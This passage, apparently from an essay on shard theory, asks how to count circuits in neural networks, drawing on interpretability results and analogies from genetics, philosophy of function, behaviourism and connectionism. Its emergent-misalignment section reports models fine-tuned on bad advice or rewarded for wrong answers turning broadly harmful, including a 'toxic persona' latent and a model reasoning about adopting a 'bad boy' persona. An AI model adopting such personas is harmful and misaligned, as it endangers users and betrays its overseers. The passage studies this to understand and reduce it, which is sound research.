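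Backup circuits occur in language models. In 2022 and 2023, researchers found that when they ablated one attention head, later heads sometimes made up for part of its contribution, an effect they called self-repair. Those experiments used models much smaller than today's largest, so we can't infer from them how much self-repair to expect in current models.

The experiments on the maze agent are not a full test of this kind. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* set 16 late channels to zero at once in one maze. The action probabilities changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. Backup circuits could explain this, but so could a signal spread over many more channels. The paper also notes that zero is an unnatural value for some channels, such as one that normally stays between about 20 and 55. Turner came closer when he combined the cheese and top-right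 vectors, because he compared each change alone with both together, but he shifted the activity of a whole layer rather than ablating two known circuits.

Even if the effects of two circuits add up exactly, that wouldn't show that the circuits belong to different shards. Channels 55 and 88 might push the agent towards the cheese through entirely separate mechanisms, but the causal-role criterion would still put them in one shard because they push towards the same thing.

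### Two paths to one sum

The result of the test can also depend on the scale of measurement, as an example from a language model shows. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. An online explainer, *LLMs are not the black box you were promised*, describes how the model adds small whole numbers. One path estimates the size of the answer, another works out its last digit exactly, and the model then combines the two. For 36 + 59, the size path might narrow the answer to between 88 and 97 and the digit path to numbers ending in 5, which leaves only 95.

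Suppose there are 100 possible answers and each path alone narrows them to ten equally likely ones. Ablating either path lowers the probability of the right answer from 1 to 0.1, a loss of 0.9. Ablating both lowers it to 0.01, a loss of 0.99. That is much less than the sum of the separate losses, 1.8, so the paths look like two steps in one chain. But each ablation divides the probability by 10 and both together divide it by 100, so on a logarithmic scale the effects add up exactly and the paths look separate. The logarithmic scale is better here because a softmax turns sums of scores into products of probabilities.

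The size path and the digit path are doubtful examples of shards. Trigger would group them together, since both are active on the same problems. Causal role would too, if the role is to help produce the right sum. If the role is to favour particular answers, they differ, because the size path supports 94 as well as 95 and the digit path supports 85 as well as 95.

The history criterion is little help here, because reward probably didn't build either path. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models develop their own strategies for solving problems as they train on large amounts of data. A model can learn simple sums by predicting text, before any reinforcement learning. The paths are also only hypotheses about the original model, because *Circuit Tracing*, which introduces the method, traces the steps of a computation in a "replacement model" that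 approximates parts of the original. Ablating the matching components in the original would be one way to test them.

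## What if circuits with different training histories do the same job?

The maze agent learned from one kind of reward and seems to have ended up with several circuits. The opposite could also happen, with two kinds of reward producing circuits that have the same effect. Suppose a baby gets juice for grabbing a pouch, and on other occasions gets applause for it. Sugar and applause are different rewards, but both encourage grabbing. Whether the baby has one pouch-grabbing shard or two depends on what the rewards did inside it. It is easy to confuse three situations:

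| Situation | Example | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | Juice built a grabbing circuit, and applause strengthened it | One circuit with two histories |
| Duplicate mechanisms | Juice built one grabbing circuit, and applause built another in the same baby | Two circuits with one effect |
| Matching mechanisms | Juice taught one baby to grab, and applause taught another baby | One circuit in each of two babies |

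The criteria disagree about how many shards one policy has only when it contains duplicate mechanisms, which are two shards under the history criterion but one under the causal-role criterion. A shared mechanism is hard to classify by history because it belongs with both the circuits juice built and those applause built, but it is still only one circuit. Matching mechanisms in two babies don't change the count for either baby. They do give some reason to expect that a single baby given both rewards would develop a shared mechanism, and most of the evidence about language models is indirect in this way.

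### One direction from several kinds of bad advice

Much of that evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, where narrow training produces broad misconduct. Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning rather than reward, but they are still useful here because they train copies of the same model on different data and get similar misconduct from each copy.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on harmful advice about subjects such as medicine and finance. They recorded a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it processed misaligned answers and while it processed aligned ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of possible activity. If $v$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, one can remove it from the activity $h$ by subtracting the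 part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Adding the direction to an ordinary model made it misaligned. Removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned, according to a summary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The directions from models trained on different data were also alike, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite).

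Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this result depends on the training sets having much the same format. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo and Qwen, on a wider range of data. Some of it was advice rewritten as computer code with the content unchanged:

| Base model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
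| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which had given misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

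Two models can share a mechanism even if their directions have a low cosine similarity, because each direction may mix several components. Let $s$, $p$ and $q$ be three mutually perpendicular directions of length 1. The mixtures $2s + p$ and $2s + q$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while $s + 2p$ and $s + 2q$ have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, though both pairs share the component $s$. The models trained on code and on advice could therefore share a mechanism that makes up only a small part of each direction. But the increase to 15.28% is hard to explain this way, and it refutes the claim that one model's direction will always cure another model.

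### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the parts of a model's activity that control misconduct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into 2.1 million latents and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They then tested each latent by adding its direction to the original model or subtracting it from the misaligned models. Ten latents strongly controlled misconduct in both tests.

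The strongest, latent 10, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, and the team calls it the "toxic persona" latent. The increase in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one, whether the training data was code or advice. Several of the other latents relate to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues think the model learned these characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning amplified them because such characters would give the bad answers in the data. If so, the misaligned models share a mechanism that existed before any of the fine-tuning.

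They also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, using the reasoning model o3-mini and a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. The measurements of latent 10 come from supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o, while the evidence about o3-mini comes from its answers and written reasoning, so these results don't show that supervised training and reward act through one feature. Because the models are different, they could at most have matching mechanisms, and using the word "persona" for both is weak evidence even for that. A direct comparison would train copies of one model both ways and measure the same latents in each. This should be feasible with open models, since Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) have produced emergent misalignment in them by reinforcement learning.

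Later work supports the idea that the personas came first. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering individual features produced misconduct in up to 62% of an aligned model's answers and brought misconduct in misaligned models back to near its original rates. The team also searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

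In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the mechanism in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity should reflect who it took to be speaking. Removing a few directions that captured this difference throughout a later fine-tuning run reduced misconduct from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misconduct in up to 45.4% of answers.

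This is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than a similarity between finished models, but the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. If the model couldn't learn to give bad advice at all, the fact that the bad advice didn't spread is weaker evidence. Orgad, Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) by setting a small number of weights to zero before fine-tuning. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but showed less misconduct elsewhere. In most cases, zeroing weights chosen using one field also reduced misconduct from training on another.

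Li and colleagues object to describing any of this as a change of persona. Across four models fine-tuned on insecure code, misconduct was strongest on prompts that the original model represented much like the training data. The correlation between misconduct and distance from the training data averaged −0.745. When the researchers instead instructed the original models to be evil, it averaged −0.082. So fine-tuning hadn't made the models evil everywhere. The models could still share a persona feature with different triggers, if fine-tuning made the feature respond most strongly to prompts like those in the training data.

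### The same attention heads

A direction describes a model's state without showing which components produce it. To find those components, Haseeb and Tahir (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports advice. They examined 368 attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. They put each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original towards the misaligned direction.

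Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Three random picks of five would have even one head in common less than once in a thousand tries. But different training runs from one starting model tend to change many of the same parameters anyway, so a shared location isn't enough to show that the heads do the same thing. Haseeb and Tahir therefore replaced each model's top five heads with their counterparts from the original model:

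| Training data | Misconduct before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also moved the outputs of the three common heads between the fine-tuned models. The medical heads restored 59% of the effect that the financial model's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers. The other five swaps restored between 83% and 119%. These tests used only nine prompts, and the medical model wrote all the answers, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

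Strictly, these are matching mechanisms in three networks. But all three networks are copies of one original model and got the heads from it, so if that model had gone through all three kinds of training in turn, it would probably have used some of the same heads each time. The result is little evidence about networks that start from different random weights, because those networks don't come from a common original model.

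Emergent misalignment may be less uniform than its name suggests. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models and found it far from universal. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misconduct and found that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which kinds they show. If one model lies and another recommends crimes, their circuits may not be doing the same job.

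### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks that give the same answers may work them out in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1, but in their experiments the numbers wrapped at 59.

Some networks used what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm, which another team had discovered earlier. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

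Other networks used a "pizza" algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the dial. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. For example, 10 and 3 add up to 1, as do 8 and 5, and the midpoints of both pairs are on the same line. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the answers are 8 and 10.

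The difference shows in the score each algorithm gives to a possible answer $c$ for the sum $a + b$:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

On the dial, $w$ is 30°. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.71 for 8 + 5 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because the midpoint between 10 and 3 is closer to the centre. A standard network with attention used the clock algorithm, and one with its attention held constant used the pizza algorithm. On a measure that is higher when the right answer's score depends less on the difference between the two numbers, the standard network scored 0.85 and the constant-attention network scored 0.17.

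The two circuits have the same causal role if we compare only final answers, but different roles if we compare scores. The networks learned from the same sums, so similar training data doesn't guarantee similar mechanisms.

Puri and Prakash (2026) provide a rougher example in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They trained two copies of one Llama model on the same 1,000 examples, one to imitate the harmful answers and the other to prefer them to sound ones. Both came to favour harmful answers more often than before. But the angle between the model's internal states for harmful and sound answers shrank from 19° to 8° or 9° in the first copy and grew to more than 50° in the second. The angle is only a summary, and they found that it could shrink in related models without those models becoming more harmful. Still, the difference suggests that the training method can affect how a model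 comes to favour the same answers.

### Looking for duplicates in one network

None of these cases involves two circuits in one network that do the same job but have different histories. Zhong and colleagues found several copies of the pizza algorithm running in parallel in one network. Each copy spaces the numbers differently around its circle, so two numbers that are opposite in one copy may not be opposite in another. A network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left, and 91.4% with three. But all the copies came from the same training on the same task, so the history criterion would also group them together.

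GPT-2 small also has something like a duplicate. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary", and certain attention heads supply that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that when researchers removed those heads, the contribution of a set of backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Both sets of heads developed while the model was learning to predict text, without any reward. The backups may not be the only reason the lead held up. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that heads which normally work against the right name also weaken when the main heads are gone, which would help preserve the lead without duplicating the main heads' job.

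There appears to be no clear published case in which training on two kinds of reward produced duplicate circuits in one policy. This is only weak evidence that such duplicates don't occur, because interpretability researchers seldom trace circuits back to particular rewards. Finding many circuits that each reproduce a network's behaviour wouldn't be enough to show duplication. Méloux and colleagues found 85 such circuits in a network with only six hidden neurons, so most of them must overlap.

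A small calculation suggests that duplicates might be uncommon. Suppose a circuit has one weight $w$ that detects the pouch and another weight $g$ that turns the detection into a push towards grabbing, so that the push is $gw$. A small policy-gradient step of size $\epsilon$ changes each weight in proportion to the other, which changes the push by about

$$\epsilon\,(g^2 + w^2)$$

If juice has already built a circuit with both weights at 1, applause for grabbing will increase its push by $2\epsilon$. A potential second circuit with both weights at 0.1 will gain only $0.02\epsilon$, a hundredth as much. As grabbing becomes more likely, there is less left for any circuit to learn.

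The calculation assumes that the old circuit is active when the applause comes. If it isn't, its weights get no gradient, and a new circuit can form without competition. Suppose the juice circuit responds to the pouch's red label, and the baby gets applause only for picking up pouches with the label turned away. The two circuits would then have different triggers as well as different histories, and they would count as one shard only under the causal-role criterion. The two components that pushed left at the fork were like this. Real networks have many more weights and could behave differently, so this is only a reason to look first for duplicates that formed in different situations.

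### Tests for sameness

An experimenter could test whether the baby has one grabbing circuit or two by first removing the circuit that juice built. The baby should then stop grabbing in both kinds of situation if applause only strengthened that circuit, but should still grab where applause used to follow if applause built a separate one. The experimenter should also remove the applause circuit alone, and then both circuits together, in case one is a backup for the other.

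A loss in both situations doesn't prove there was only one circuit, because two separate circuits may both need the same muscles, or the same last layer of a network. Haseeb and Tahir's heads could likewise be shared by several mechanisms, each with its own trigger. The test is more informative when one circuit keeps working without the other, since they then can't be the same circuit.

The experimenter could also train one behaviour further and see whether the other changes. If punishing the baby for grabbing in the applause situation makes it grab less in the juice situation, the two behaviours probably share parameters. But components with opposite roles can share parameters too, as in the fork example, and almost any training may have some effect on the other behaviour. Nadaf calculated how far the first step of several kinds of training would move a model towards misaligned answers.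 A random change scored about 0.000003, insecure code 0.0192 and harmless chat 0.0233. An experimenter who tested only the insecure code might have taken its score as a sign of a special connection with misalignment.

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of either secure code or correct health advice. Both kinds of retraining nearly eliminated its broad misconduct, but the model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. The habit of writing insecure code therefore seems to be partly separate from whatever makes the model misbehave in general. However, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that such rapid realignment largely disappeared in their experiments once they controlled for the length of the answers.

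Another test is to look for inputs on which the two circuits behave differently. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn its narrow misconduct without becoming generally misaligned if training also penalises it for departing from its original answers. Ordinary training leads to the general version, which fits the data better and is more robust to small disturbances. Someone who asked questions only from the training field could think the two versions were the same, though they would differ on almost any other subject.

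### Same over which inputs?

The causal-role criterion therefore needs a set of inputs. If $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the ablation effects of circuits A and B, as defined earlier, the circuits have the same role over a set of observations $S$, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, when

$$|\Delta_A(a \mid x) - \Delta_B(a \mid x)| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every action } a$$

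This condition covers only observations in $S$. If $S$ contains only kitchens where the baby can see both the pouch's label and an admiring adult, a circuit that responds to the label and a circuit that responds to the adult could have exactly the same effect. Their effects would differ when the adult left the room. Under this strict version of the criterion, adding observations to $S$ can reveal that two circuits that seemed to have the same role actually have different ones, but it can't do the reverse, because circuits that differ on one observation will still differ on it after others are added.

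In modular addition with 59 numbers, a researcher can check all 3,481 possible pairs. Nobody can check every situation that a language model or a baby might face. Anyone who claims that two circuits within either one do the same job should say which situations the claim covers, and it may fail in any situation that nobody has tested.

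## How have genes, functions, responses and beliefs been individuated in similar disputes?

Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have also used conflicting criteria to decide when two things are the same gene, response or belief. The comparisons below are only analogies, and none fits shards in every respect.

### Genes

Before the 1950s, most geneticists thought of the gene as indivisible. According to a lecture outline from Portland State University, they held that a gene had a single function and that neither mutation nor recombination (the exchange of pieces between chromosomes) could divide it. If they were right, counting genes by function, mutation or recombination should have given the same number.

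Seymour Benzer showed that it doesn't by studying a region called rII in the DNA of T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. A virus with a mutation there can't multiply in one strain of the bacterium, K, but can in another, B.

Geneticists use a complementation test to find out whether two mutants have lost the same function. They infect K cells with both mutant viruses at once, and each virus brings its own copy of the region. If the mutations damaged different functions, each copy supplies what the other lacks and the viruses multiply. If the mutations damaged the same function, neither copy can supply it and the viruses don't multiply. As a control, they put both mutations on one copy and leave the other undamaged. The viruses should then multiply wherever the mutations lie, because the undamaged copy can perform every function. Geneticists call the control the cis arrangement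 and the arrangement with one mutation on each copy trans.

Biology Pages, an online textbook, gives trans results for five rII mutants. The table shows whether the viruses grew in each pairing, with the mutants reordered so that those with matching results are next to each other:

| | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 | Mutant 4 | Mutant 3 | Mutant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant 1 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
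| Mutant 2 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mutant 4 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mutant 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mutant 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Mutants 1, 2 and 4 can't help one another, but any of them can help 3 or 5. Mutants 3 and 5 can't help each other. The five mutants therefore fall into two groups, each missing a different function.

According to Harvard University's *Benzer Phage System*, each group of mutations lay in one of two neighbouring segments of the region, which Benzer called A and B. He named such a segment a cistron and defined it by "a function which is unitary as defined by the cis-trans test". Harvard University credits the test to Edward Lewis, who worked on flies.

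Recombination gave a much smaller unit. Biologists had known since 1946 that viruses infecting the same cell can mix their genes (Discover, *Farewell, Seymour Benzer*). Benzer could therefore grow two mutants together in strain B. Any offspring that then grew in K would show that an exchange had produced an undamaged copy. Benzer (1959) used this test to determine whether two mutations overlapped. Undamaged offspring appeared even when both mutations were in the same cistron, so recombination could divide a functional unit.

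Benzer used "recon" for the smallest piece of DNA that recombination can exchange but not divide, and "muton" for the smallest piece whose alteration can produce a mutant. His results put the recon at less than two nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA. A cistron in the rII region contains hundreds of nucleotides.

The functional unit, the cistron, kept the name "gene". LibreTexts' *Fundamental Properties of Genes* says that the complementation test defines a cistron, "which is a gene". Keeping the name for this unit was sensible because biologists mostly used genes to explain what an organism could or couldn't do, and a cistron usually corresponds to one protein chain. The smaller units were still useful for mapping, but their names fell out of use once biologists could talk about nucleotides directly.

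Unlike overlap between trigger sets, failure to complement also usually sorts mutants into separate groups. But a deletion that damages both A and B won't complement a mutant from either group, and two damaged copies of some proteins can combine into one that works. Biologists have since found genes that overlap or lie inside other genes, so even the functional unit no longer has a simple boundary.

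Benzer's three units were all lengths of the same DNA, so he could put them on one map and see that the smaller ones fitted inside the larger. A shard researcher can't do this with reward history, trigger and causal role, because they have no common scale and their groups can overlap without one containing the other, as they did in the policy at the fork. A trained network also has only one copy of each component. Ablating two components together shows what the network loses without both, but there is no second copy to supply what the first has lost.

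### Functions

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but most people would say that only pumping is their function. In *Functions* (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright explained the difference by asking why hearts are there. On his account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and if Z results from X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump.

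Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's definition of function in 1976. A scientist notices gas leaking from a hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, so by Wright's definition knocking him out is its function. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), avoid this result by requiring a history of selection. Roughly, a heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that caused natural selection to favour them. The leak has no such function because it doesn't descend from earlier leaks that knocked people out.

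Robert Cummins took the opposite approach in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He separated why a part exists from what it does, and defined its function as what it contributes to some ability of the larger system. A heart, whatever its origin, functions as a pump when we explain how the body circulates blood. If we were explaining how a doctor can detect a faulty valve, the heart's thumping would have a function too.

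Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) contains a hard case for accounts that define function by history, though the paper is about thought and meaning. Davidson imagines lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and can't mean anything by his words. On the selection account, Swampman's heart has no function either, because he has no ancestors.

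| Case | Function by history of selection | Function by present contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy heart | To pump blood | To pump blood |
| Heart too deformed to pump | To pump blood, which it fails to do | None in circulation |
| Sound of the heartbeat | None | To reveal faults, if we are explaining diagnosis |
| Swampman's heart | None | To pump blood |

The deformed heart is the best case for individuating functions by their history. Doctors say it is malfunctioning, which implies that it has a function it isn't performing. Cummins's account allows a comparison with other hearts, but it has trouble explaining why pumping is this heart's function.

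Millikan accepted that Swampman's parts have no functions in her sense. She argued in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that her definition was theoretical, like the identification of water with H₂O, and not an analysis of what people ordinarily mean, so intuitions about an imaginary replica would be weak evidence against it. In *On Swampkinds* (1996) she added that what we learn about one person tends to hold for others because people share a history of copying and selection. Swampman doesn't share that history, so predictions about him based on other people would be true only by accident. This is a good reason for biologists to use historical categories, but a doctor who knew that Swampman was an exact replica could still use an ordinary textbook to treat his heart.

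On the selection account, a trait's function also depends on which part of its history counts. The ancestors of penguins used their wings to fly, and penguins use theirs to swim. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994) that a trait's function depends on the recent selection that has maintained it, so the function of a penguin's wing is swimming. Anyone who groups circuits by their rewards faces a similar choice if early rewards built a circuit and later ones maintained it for a different reason.

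Godfrey-Smith argued in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity* (1993) that biologists need both concepts of function because they answer different questions. The concept based on selection explains why organisms have a trait and allows for malfunction, while the one based on present contribution explains how the organism works. Many philosophers now accept some version of this pluralism. Ron Amundson and George Lauder pointed out in *Function Without Purpose* (1994) that anatomists regularly analyse what a structure does without knowing what selected it.

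Amundson and Lauder also noted that anatomists generally classify an organ as a heart by its descent from a common ancestral organ, not by its function. A theory of functions can explain what a part is for without settling how many parts there are, but criteria for shards must settle how many shards there are. Reward history also differs from evolutionary history. Natural selection favours some variants over others across generations of copying, whereas reward changes the weights of a single network in place and may encourage an action by weakening a circuit that opposed it. Swampman does have a close counterpart in a network that has never been trained but happens to have the same weights as a trained one.

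### Responses

Psychologists who study behaviour have to group it before they can measure it. B. F. Skinner took up this problem in his 1935 paper *The Generic Nature of the Concepts of Stimulus and Response*. He later summed up its argument by saying that nobody can observe a reflex on a single occasion (quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, 2019). An animal never pulls back its leg in exactly the same way twice, so calling two such movements "the flexion reflex" already puts them in a class.

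Skinner developed the point in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938; reissued by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2016). He considered defining a reflex as any response that moves the animal's centre of gravity north. This definition is clear, but it groups unrelated activities, and no small set of stimuli produces them all. Flexion, by contrast, is produced by a few kinds of stimulus, chiefly harmful ones applied somewhere within a large area of skin. Skinner took this as evidence that flexion is a real unit of the animal's behaviour.

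This test rules out bad classes but can leave several good ones. For example, if we count only flexions in one direction, we can find a smaller area of skin that produces them. To choose between levels, Skinner looked at how the strength of a response changed during an experiment. He argued in the 1935 paper that the right level is the one at which these changes become orderly and their graphs smooth. A class that is too broad mixes responses that change differently, and one that is too narrow leaves out responses that would have followed the same curve.

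Skinner's best-known experiments measured how often a hungry rat pressed a lever to get food. A rat can press with either paw or with its nose, and no two presses are identical. But the frequency of pressing rises in an orderly way when food follows and falls in an orderly way when the food stops. Skinner called this class of responses an operant. Its members share a consequence, since each of them moves the lever, but he also expected them to change together. *Cumulative Record. Chapter 34*, in an extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation, states the rule that a property can't define a class until experiments have shown that the class is real. In another extract from the Foundation, Skinner rejects any other way of defining psychological concepts.

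Suppose a rat presses a lever for food with either paw, and the experimenter stops rewarding left-paw presses but still rewards right-paw presses. If right-paw presses also fall at first, the two have some tendency to change together. Skinner called this induction, in which a change in the strength of one response is accompanied by a similar but smaller change in another that shares some of its properties. If right-paw presses continue at the same rate, treating both as one response would hide a real difference.

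The classes can also change. If pressing brings food only while a light is on, the rat at first presses more in the dark too, but stops doing so after enough unrewarded presses. Pressing in the light and pressing in the dark are then two different responses, even though the movement and its effect on the lever are the same. Charles Catania, in *The Concept of the Operant in the Analysis of Behavior* (1973), distinguished the class of responses that the experimenter decides to reward from the class that the reward changes. For example, an experimenter who rewards only hard presses may get more medium ones too.

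Skinner therefore used shared consequences to propose a group of responses, and confirmed the group by checking that its members changed together. That criterion suited him because he wanted to predict and control what an animal would do under further reward, and a class whose members change separately is little use for that. He did not apply it in the same way to reflexes. *The Behavior of Organisms* counts two reflexes when two stimuli produce the same response, as when a hand movement and a faint sound each contribute to making a baby blink. An operant has no stimulus that reliably forces it out, so Skinner could not sort operants by stimulus.

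Beren, an AI researcher who blogs under that name, jokes that shard theory looks like people reinventing behaviourism, but for agents it is true of. But Skinner grouped responses, whereas a shard is a group of computations inside the agent. If two separate circuits both made a rat press a lever, and the number of presses each caused always rose and fell together, Skinner would have counted one operant where a neuroscientist might count two mechanisms. A researcher with access to a network's weights can also calculate how an update will affect another response, as in the example of the shared gain, while Skinner had to train the animal to find out.

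### Beliefs

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that in common sense, beliefs and desires are separate states, each with a meaning, and each able to cause behaviour while others stay idle. They call this propositional modularity. In their example, Alice goes to her office. She wanted to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, who she thought would be there. Either desire could have led her to go, but by common sense it is possible that only one of them did. They think that some neural networks don't have propositional modularity.

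To show why, they trained a small network to judge whether 16 statements were true. Ten were, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were not, such as "Fish have legs". Each statement was encoded as a pattern of 16 ones and zeros, which the network passed through four hidden units to a single output. It had 73 adjustable numbers (68 connection weights and five biases). Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set.

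Every answer depended on many weights, each of which contributed to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's stored information that dogs have fur helped to cause a particular output. They also trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from the first network's, and no separate part of it stored the new fact. They argue that indefinitely many such networks could store the fact that dogs have fur while having nothing else in common that a theory of networks could describe.

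Some critics suggested looking for the belief in the activity of the hidden units. When the network received "Dogs have fur", the four units had activity levels of 21, 75, 73 and 12, a different pattern from those that other statements produced. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the statement, whereas people still believe that kangaroos are marsupials when they aren't thinking about kangaroos. They also reject treating the lasting tendency to produce the pattern as the belief, because it depends on the same weights as the network's other tendencies, so one can't be active while another is idle.

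Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994). They objected to the assumption that using one representation means using all the others that share its nodes and connections, and built a network as a counterexample. According to Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), each representation is stored across this network but can still be added or deleted individually.

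A made-up memory with two weights shows how this is possible. Its output is $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where a positive output means yes and a negative output means no. The question "Do dogs have fur?" is the input $(1, 1)$, and "Do fish have fur?" is $(1, -1)$.

| What the memory stores | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Answer about dogs | Answer about fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
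| Fish don't have fur | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The weights that store both facts are the sum of the weights that store each one. Deleting the fact about fish changes both weights but leaves the answer about dogs at 1. The fact about fish contributes exactly zero to that answer, so we can say that the other fact caused it.

This works because the two inputs are at right angles. If the patterns overlapped, as many did in Ramsey and colleagues' network, each fact could affect the answer to the other question. Their network also has a hidden layer, so the contributions needn't add up. The small memory is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that shared weights rule out separate causes, but it doesn't show that their network has separate beliefs. Ramsey made a related complaint about Forster and Saidel's network, that none of its parts was both causally separate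 and really distributed. He was more willing to concede that networks that store the same fact might have something in common.

Egan thinks the original argument fails even without a counterexample. She sees no reason to conclude that the representation of a fact can't cause anything just because no separate part of the network represents that fact. Something can be a single cause in one science and a complicated arrangement of parts in another. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which she says biochemists had yet to characterise. That was a poor choice, since they had traced the condition to one changed amino acid in the 1950s, but her general point doesn't depend on the example.

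Tracing a belief to the experience that produced it is harder. Robins, a philosopher of memory, argues that distributed storage gives us no way to track the causal history of individual memories. In the two-weight memory, someone who knows only that the weights are 0 and 1 can answer both questions, but can't tell whether the facts were stored at the same time or one after the other.

Both sides mostly argued about causal role, because common sense explains actions by citing particular beliefs and desires. They disagreed about whether particular beliefs and desires could play that role in a distributed network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as "still controversial". It adds the objection that networks like the one Ramsey and colleagues used, in which signals travel only forwards, are too simple to explain even short-term memory.

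Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found that the network stored its facts separately in some hidden way. Parameter decomposition looks for something like this. The experiment on Tiger Woods and golf used a different kind of network, but it makes such separation more than a logical possibility, at least for some facts.

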